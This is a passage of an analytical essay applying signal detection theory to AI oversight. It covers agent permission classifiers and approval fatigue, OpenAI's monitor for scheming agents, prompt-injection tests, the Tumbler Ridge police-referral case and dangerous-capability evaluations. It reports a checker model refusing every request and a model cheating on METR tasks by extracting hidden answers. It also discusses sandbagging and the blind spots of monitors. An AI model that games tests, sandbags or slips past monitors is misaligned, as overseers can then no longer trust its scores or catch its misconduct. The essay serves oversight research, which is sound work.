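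Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions under a common procedure. When the requests left out the rules, telling the models who owned each file, among other details, barely changed the miss rate, which was 59% instead of 58%. A model can't use the fact that a file belongs to a colleague without the rule that colleagues' files are off limits. Including the rules in the requests cut misses to 9%, and also including the output of earlier commands cut them to 2%.

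A stronger model didn't solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but Opus had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

It is debatable whether breaking an unstated rule should count as a miss. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 agent actions in simulated office tasks, and reached no clear majority on 28. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own data. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous operation but mistook something the user said for permission.

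A human reviewer ought to have an advantage here, because a user knows which branches they meant even if they never typed it. Anthropic's trial couldn't measure this advantage because it used commands that were clearly dangerous whoever had asked for them. Those cases suit the classifier best. For vague requests, it may work better to ask the user one question about the limits at the start than to show them 50 commands later. When Yang and colleagues had the agents redo all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised action.

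### Why people miss rare dangers

In Anthropic's trial, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's hit rate stayed flat. This kind of decline is usually called alarm fatigue. People who get many alarms, nearly all of them false, stop paying attention to them. Anthropic calls its version approval fatigue.

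The hit rate may have fallen because the testers became worse at recognising danger, or because they became more reluctant to reject prompts. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.2. But if that rate dropped from 3% to 0.5% by the end, their d′ stayed at 0.9 and only their criterion rose. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish how often the testers rejected harmless prompts early and late in a session.

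Laboratory experiments on visual search point to the criterion. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They told them to treat it like airport security. Each person went through 1,400 screens in blocks where tools were common, uncommon or rare. These are the results for the ten people who couldn't go back and change an answer:

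| Screens with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, but d′ didn't change. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′. The small studies tended to show the biggest shifts, so the average shift is probably somewhat inflated.

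The expected-cost rule also requires more evidence when targets are rarer, so raising the cut-off isn't simply carelessness. A drop in prevalence from 50% to 2% multiplies the best β by 49, which at a d′ of 3.7 should raise c by about 1.0. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers raised it by about 0.8. People go wrong when a miss is so harmful that the cut-off should have been very low to begin with.

Many of the misses were also response errors, in which people saw the tool but had already pressed "no". When Fleck and Mitroff gave the other ten people a key to reverse their previous answer, their misses in the rare block fell to 10%. A user who approves a command by reflex may likewise realise the mistake a second later, but by then the command may have run. A short delay before irreversible commands would give people time to take back an approval.

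The effect probably matters in radiology too, although Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it would, because doctors spend much longer on each image. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of cases in that work had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison isn't perfect, because a clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways, but one would expect doctors to try harder with what they believe are real patients.

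Dangerous commands probably make up much less than 1% of a coding agent's commands, and people can miss a much larger share of targets that are so rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

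Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets similar feedback each time an approved command turns out to be harmless. This could explain the decline in Anthropic's trial even if testers weren't tired, since a tester who met the dangerous command late had already seen 50 harmless ones. Rest breaks would help with tiredness but wouldn't change what people had come to expect.

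*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. Detection improved only when the team mixed in short bursts of searches with many targets and told people how they had done. This changed how often people expected to see a target, but it also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion would.

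Another way to make targets less rare is to have a classifier screen the cases first. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is unauthorised and harmful. A person who reviews every command will find a real problem once in 1,000 prompts. With auto mode's published error rates, a person who reviews only the blocked commands will find one about once in six, but won't see the harmful commands that the classifier missed.

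### What can zero alerts show?

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use, but its monitor reviews sessions afterwards instead of stopping actions. In March 2026 the company reported on the monitor's first five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as an AI scheming coherently against its developers.

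About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read properly. The staff tests should also help keep reviewers alert, because they make real signals less rare.

Zero alerts at the top level could mean that there were no serious cases or that the monitor missed them. If the monitor catches one serious case in ten (a hit rate of 10%), zero alerts give 95% confidence that there were no more than about 30 serious cases. If it catches one in 100, the limit is about 300. These limits don't depend on the number of trajectories monitored. With more trajectories, the same limit is a smaller share of the total, but the limit can be calculated only if the hit rate is known.

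The absence of top-level alerts could result from a very high cut-off, which would also make the monitor miss more of the serious cases. If the monitor covered 20 million harmless trajectories without one such alert, its false-alarm rate at that level is almost certainly below 1.5 in ten million. On the bell-curve model, that puts the cut-off at least 5.1 standard deviations above the mean score for harmless trajectories. A monitor with auto mode's d′ of 3.6 would then catch at most about 6% of serious cases, and catching 90% would take a d′ of about 6.4. These estimates are uncertain, because nobody has checked that the bell curve holds that far from the mean, and a serious scheme may look very different from ordinary coding.

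The best evidence on misses is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. But this covers only what employees noticed, as with Anthropic's 52 cases. The method that Evans and colleagues used on radiologists would give a better estimate. OpenAI could plant realistic examples of serious misbehaviour in the normal flow of trajectories and publish the share that triggers a top-level alert.

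An attack success rate of zero can also reflect the agent's behaviour rather than the monitor's skill. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack its agents. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. With no permission checks, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch.

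Developers will also have to keep repeating such measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, which in signal detection terms means that discriminability is falling.

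## When should a flagged user be reported to the police?

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

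OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

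### Four thresholds in a row

This alarm has several stages, each with its own cut-off. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how they work:

| Stage | What it looks for | What happened in June 2025 | What a false alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Signs of a broken rule or of harm | The system flagged the account | A stranger reads a private conversation |
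| Human review | A broken rule or a risk of violence, judged in context | Reviewers took the case further | More staff read the conversation |
| Ban | A serious breach of the rules | OpenAI closed the account | The user loses the account but can appeal |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to others | OpenAI told nobody | Police may question or detain a harmless person |

A false alarm does more harm at each successive stage, so by the expected-cost rule each stage should require more evidence than the one before. Banning someone without reporting them is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The last two stages also detect different things, since a person can break the rules on violent content out of morbid curiosity and be no danger to anyone.

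The drawback of a sequence is that every stage has to catch a dangerous user. Suppose automated detection catches 90% of dangerous users, reviewers forward 90% of those, and the final decision is to report half of the forwarded users to the police. Only about 40% of dangerous users are then reported. Improving automated detection to 99% would raise that to 45%, but improving the final decision to 90% instead would raise it to 73%. Van Rootselaar was caught at every stage except the final decision.

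After OpenAI banned her, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company's system for spotting returning users missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public. Banning users without reporting them can make them harder to monitor, because it cuts off the evidence that their later conversations would have provided.

### What is confirmed and what is alleged

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban and the second account. It also confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, which summarises a Vancouver Sun report. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities.

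It is less certain what OpenAI's staff recommended. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some reportedly saw a risk of imminent and serious harm and wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia makes much the same allegation in a lawsuit. Altman's apology didn't mention any such recommendation, and no court has tested the claim.

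If the allegation is true, the reviewers and the leaders drew different conclusions from the same evidence because they had different criteria, like radiologists who classify the same X-ray differently, and better detection would not have helped. If the reviewers saw nothing imminent either, the conversations may have looked like many harmless ones, which would be a problem of discriminability. Outsiders have been unable to check because the conversations have stayed private. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered their release.

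### From planning to risk

O'Leary wrote to the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user may now count as a risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She said that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under these criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

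Asking for signs of risk instead of a plan lowers the criterion, and the experts might also improve discriminability. O'Leary gave no error rates, so we can't tell how much either has changed.

The rule still includes the word "imminent", although the shooting came eight months after the ban. Either the conversations suggested an earlier attack, or OpenAI now reads the word loosely. A strict reading would exclude anyone who thinks about an attack for months before acting.

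O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the work with experts had begun several months earlier, so OpenAI had probably started to loosen its criteria before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI had records of an account that met them and had told nobody. A lower threshold doesn't affect old cases unless someone goes back through them, and O'Leary didn't mention any such search. Rechecking the accounts already banned for violence would take fairly little work.

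### What does it cost to report the wrong person?

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a referral that ended in an arrest. Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

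The referral may have saved a child's life if the man meant what he wrote, but if he didn't, he lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son because of a false alarm. We may never know which, because the arrest prevented anyone from seeing whether he would have acted. The same problem affects referrals in general, so even a complete record of arrests and charges would give only a rough idea of their precision.

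Many more people lose privacy than are arrested, since reviewers read conversations that they then dismiss. And some people who are angry or frightened by their own thoughts may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported to the police. This harm is hard to count because it falls partly on people whom OpenAI never flags. It could also cause misses, since people who say less give the detection system less evidence. ChatGPT would also get fewer chances to calm them down or direct them to professional help, as OpenAI trains it to do.

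OpenAI has since added responses less drastic than calling the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation if someone fixates on seriously harming another person. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. It already notifies parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and is working on doing the same for pauses. A needless pause does far less harm than a needless police visit, so these responses can have a much lower cut-off, just as a fallback can have a lower one than a refusal. But someone whose chat ends can go elsewhere, as Van Rootselaar did after her ban.

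### How much can one miss show?

The people at OpenAI who say they would refer the Tumbler Ridge case to the police today now know how it ended. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts it banned in 2025 whose owners never hurt anyone. Those correct rejections don't make the news the way a miss does.

The right decision depends heavily on the missing number, which is how many accounts like Van Rootselaar's there are for every attacker. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mass shooting is as bad as 100,000 needless referrals and that the police would prevent one shooting in ten if they had a tip. A referral is then worthwhile if the user has more than about a one in 10,000 chance of attacking. One known miss doesn't show whether there were 1,000 such accounts per attacker, in which case OpenAI should have reported them all, or 100,000, in which case reporting them all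 would have done more harm than good.

The one-in-ten figure can also be disputed. British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. The Next Web points out that nobody can know whether the police would have acted on a report, or whether they could legally have intervened.

OpenAI could reduce the influence of hindsight with a test like the one Evans and colleagues gave radiologists. It could remove identifying details from the June 2025 conversations, mix them into a large batch of other flagged cases from that year, and give the batch to reviewers who don't recognise the case. It could then see whether the reviewers refer this account to the police and how many of the others they refer.

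### Was the old criterion wrong anyway?

There is a good argument that this threshold was badly chosen even on what OpenAI knew in June 2025. A rule that requires evidence of a plan will miss people who don't write their plans down. If half of all dangerous users mention a target, half mention the means and half mention the timing, and these are independent, only one in eight mentions all three. OpenAI apparently began revising the rule before the shooting, which suggests that its weakness was already visible.

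The relevant base rate is how common danger is among the accounts OpenAI was considering reporting to the police, not among all of ChatGPT's users. Automated detection and human review had already ruled out nearly all users by that point, so danger must be much more common among the accounts that remained. OpenAI could have counted those accounts.

The reported dissent is weaker evidence than it looks. The employees who wanted to call the police were right without the benefit of hindsight, but a reviewer who recommends a referral in every doubtful case will also be right eventually. To assess the employees' judgment, we need to know how often they recommended referrals for people who turned out to be harmless.

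The argument against requiring evidence of a plan is persuasive because it depends on how such a rule works, not on what happened in February. Without the conversations and the number of similar cases, it is harder to say whether OpenAI should have reported this particular account.

### One published figure

OpenAI has published only one count of its referrals under the new criteria, more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests or charges. The published information therefore doesn't show whether the new criteria have increased referrals or how many referrals were correct. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

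ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals a quarter is at most about one user in a million. With the invented costs above, 800 referrals a year would be worthwhile if they included one future mass shooter every 12 years or so. That suggests OpenAI could reasonably report more people. But more referrals would leave the police less time for each tip and could cause alarm fatigue. The chance that a tip prevents an attack would then fall below one in ten.

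OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page does give an exact count of reports of suspected child exploitation, 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Similar counts for violence, showing how many accounts reached each stage and what the police found, would let outsiders begin to judge the threshold.

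### Is there a duty to warn?

Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala survived the shooting with a permanent brain injury, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. She alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about weapons and earlier attacks. That would be a failure to refuse, separate from the failure to report.

Most of the later cases are in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports that 30 more people sued, bringing the total to 37 claims. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributes the new suits to OpenAI's decision to leave mediation.

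British Columbia filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, accusing OpenAI of negligence for not alerting the police. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the court the week before to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. The company argued that they belong in British Columbia because they concern local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

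According to The Next Web, Canada has no law that requires AI companies to report threats they find, and OpenAI's new criteria are voluntary. The plaintiffs therefore have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to act anyway. Common law doesn't usually oblige anyone to protect strangers from a third person, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

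Unlike a therapist, OpenAI has never met its users and has hundreds of millions of them. Van Rootselaar's conversations also may not have named a victim. But trained staff read them and thought them serious enough for a ban. If courts recognise a duty, companies will have a reason to report more people, including more harmless ones. A report also doesn't guarantee safety. In the Tarasoff case, the therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go, and he killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later.

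## How reliably can tests show that a model has become dangerous?

Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it can, for example, break into a company's network or guide a novice through making a virus. These capability evaluations are detectors too. The evidence is a test score, and the cut-off is the score at which the developer acts.

### One hundred questions and a line at 50

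Suppose a test draws 100 questions at random from a very large bank, and a developer acts if a model gets at least 50 right. A model counts as dangerous if it could answer more than half of the bank. One that could answer 55% will score 55 on average, but its score will vary with the questions drawn, with a standard deviation of about five points. The test will miss this model about 13% of the time. A model that could answer 45% counts as harmless, but the test will flag it about 18% of the time. The two models' average scores are ten points apart, which is about two standard deviations, so d′ is about 2.

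More questions reduce this kind of error. With 1,000 questions and a line at 500, both error rates fall below 0.1%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

A test can also miss a dangerous model because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can lower the score. If weak elicitation makes the 55% model perform like a 45% model, the 100-question test misses it about 82% of the time. A longer test makes this worse because it measures the weakened performance more precisely. With 1,000 questions, the test misses the model 99.9% of the time.

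A developer can allow for this by acting at a score below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic uses a similar safety margin for its misuse classifiers. If the developer acts on scores of 40 or above, the 100-question test misses the 55% model about once in 1,000 times under full elicitation, and 13% of the time if incomplete elicitation lowers the model's expected score by ten points. But under full elicitation, the test also flags the 45% model about 87% of the time.

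Whether the margin is worth having depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm and on how good the elicitation is. If the two models are equally common and elicitation is perfect, a line at 40 beats a line at 50 only when a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. If weak elicitation lowers every model's score by ten points, 40 is the better line even when a miss is only a quarter as bad as a false alarm. A ten-point margin can also be too small. If weak elicitation lowers scores by 20 points, a line at 40 still misses the 55% model 83% of the time.

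### Ruling danger out and establishing it

A score of 41 or lower on the 100 questions rules out, with 95% confidence, that the model could answer half the bank. A score of 59 or higher establishes, with the same confidence, that it could answer more than half. Anything from 42 to 58 does neither, so a developer needs a rule for what to do in between:

| Rule | Acts at | Misses the 55% model | Flags the 45% model | Misses the 55% model if elicitation costs ten points |
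|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if the test establishes danger | 59 | 76% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Act at the halfway mark | 50 | 13% | 18% | 82% |
| Act unless the test rules danger out | 42 | 0.3% | 76% | 24% |
| Act ten points below the halfway mark | 40 | 0.1% | 87% | 13% |

The choice of rule also determines which error becomes more common when a test is crude. With only 25 questions, a developer that acts unless the test rules out danger would flag the 45% model 94% of the time instead of 76%. A developer that acts only when the test establishes danger would miss the 55% model 94% of the time instead of 76%. The first rule gives a developer that wants to avoid needless safeguards a reason to build better tests, whereas under the second, a poor test makes it less likely to have to add safeguards at all.

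Developers have used the more cautious rule in some important cases. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people trying to make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards meant for models that do. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework, so it scaled up testing of its safeguards.

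Some tests are better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that fails a written virology exam is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but passing doesn't establish danger, because laboratory work also takes hands-on skill. A simulated network break-in is better for establishing danger. A model that takes over a realistic network without help has shown that it can, while one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another try.

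The number of attempts can change what testers conclude. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success fails three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so testers who stopped after three could easily have concluded that the model couldn't finish the simulation. It would fail ten in a row only 3% of the time.

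### Errors that more questions cannot fix

A test can measure the wrong thing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared developers' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) and found that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. Earlier in 2026, AISI acknowledged that its cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests models, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could therefore get full marks for an attack that a real security team would have detected and stopped. Tests can also understate danger, for example if a model works alone in the test but alongside a skilled criminal in reality.

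Elicitation is hard because there is no natural point at which to stop. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, prompts and connected tools. They also depend on its budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, but it gave three older models only five runs at that length, compared with 15 runs of up to ten million. The estimates were therefore least certain at the largest budgets, where a model was most likely to show its full ability.

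Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview and found it stronger. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it finished The Last Ones six times in ten, and also finished an industrial control range that no earlier model had finished. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the industrial control result is harder to dismiss. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one needs a safety margin in case the later one is more capable.

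Safeguards can also hide ability, because a model scores lower when it refuses a question it could have answered. AISI therefore tests with cyber safeguards off. Most of the scores that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives for the company's publicly available models come from tests with safeguards on. That is reasonable for customers choosing a product, but the scores can't show what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

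Models can distort their own scores in either direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes overstates the model's ability to do the task as intended, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Running more tasks of the same kind wouldn't show which way of counting is right.

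A model could also recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the 55% model deliberately gave wrong answers to a fifth of the questions it could answer, it would average 44%, and a line at 50% would miss it 87% of the time. A safety margin helps against a model that holds back by a fixed amount, but not against one that has learned where the line is, because that model can aim for a score just below it.

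Finally, a test can become too easy. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. Two models that both get full marks may differ greatly in ability, but the benchmark can't measure the difference. Biology tests are also becoming too easy. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 for several models on long virology tasks. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer be used to rule out danger, and a pass may never have been enough to show that a model is dangerous.

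### The UK's hardest cyber range

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The Last Ones had a deliberately planted weakness for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

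| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to establish an ability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. If it had failed ten out of ten attempts, for instance, a true success rate of up to 26% would still be plausible.

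AISI's chief executive said he had expected the range to last much longer. Both Astra models always succeed on it, so the success rate can't show which is better, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time, so a graded measure is worth recording alongside pass or fail.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second condition, since the models had to find their own way through a protected network. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier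 ranges.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test that is more relevant to the other condition. The security company had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, solved 14% to 17% of the challenges at each of the three lower levels. GPT-6 Astra's scores are far enough below 100% that the test can still distinguish future models. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

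Zero Energy is still a proxy. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the result may overstate how they would do against an alert company. But the models had a perfect record, so the overstatement would have to be large for the result to be a false alarm. The rule of acting unless danger can be ruled out produced an early hit here, because OpenAI acted before the full result was available. When the company said in August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, it had only preliminary results. AISI published its findings on 1 December, when both Astra models were already in use.

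### Anthropic's biology judgements

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range in which a model can carry out the whole attack. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

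Anthropic has treated several models in 2026 as past the lower threshold, CB-1, but short of the higher one, CB-2. In June, it called the CB-2 decision for Claude Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It again judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September, places that model at CB-1. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

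His doubt is reasonable, because nobody has seen a model with CB-2 capabilities. A developer can locate the noise hump by testing models that it believes are safe. But it has no models known to be dangerous, so it can't locate the signal hump or estimate how many dangerous models a given cut-off would miss.

Human experts are a partial substitute. On a task that involved predicting what a biological sequence does, Mythos Preview beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology but didn't consistently match the 90th. Whether that counts as replacing rare talent depends on the threshold chosen. Anthropic could also check the test by giving it to a few scientists with the expertise CB-2 describes. If they scored no higher than ordinary specialists, a model's low score would offer little reassurance.

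A judgement about one model can depend on an earlier judgement about another. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, and placed it on the same side of both biology thresholds. That is sensible if the judgement on Mythos 5 was right, but any error in it carries over to Opus 5, so a second reassuring verdict adds little evidence to the first.

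Treating a model as dangerous can be justified even when it probably hasn't crossed a threshold. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 20% chance (an invented figure) that a model had crossed CB-2. The expected-cost rule would favour treating the model as dangerous if a miss were more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

### What could a trial with 153 novices detect?

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to give it to some and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks resembling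 the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to produce was harmless.

The main outcome was finishing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

We can estimate what this rules out by treating the trial as a detector, where the signal is a real benefit from AI and an alarm is a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and chose a sample large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer people finished. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.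 It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. With the conventional false-alarm rate of 5%, d′ was about 1.3 for the doubling and 2.3 for the tripling.

So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit but poor evidence against a moderate one. It would have needed more than 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

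Hong and colleagues got more information from the data by analysing partial progress. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the main one proved too weak, which calls for some caution, but it is the best available estimate and points to a modest benefit.

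The trial also shows how much proxies can differ. Models of that period outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Poor elicitation may explain part of the gap. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more practised users might have gained more. But heavier users did no better at growing cells.

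None of this shows that the models of late 2026 are safe. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A trial takes months to run and publish, and developers release several new models in that time.

Smaller trials are faster but can detect only large effects. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards. With ten people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores only if the true difference were more than one standard deviation. The trial also scored written plans, so it couldn't measure laboratory skill. Even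 so, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers for which the institute found any such trial.

### Tests without a trigger score

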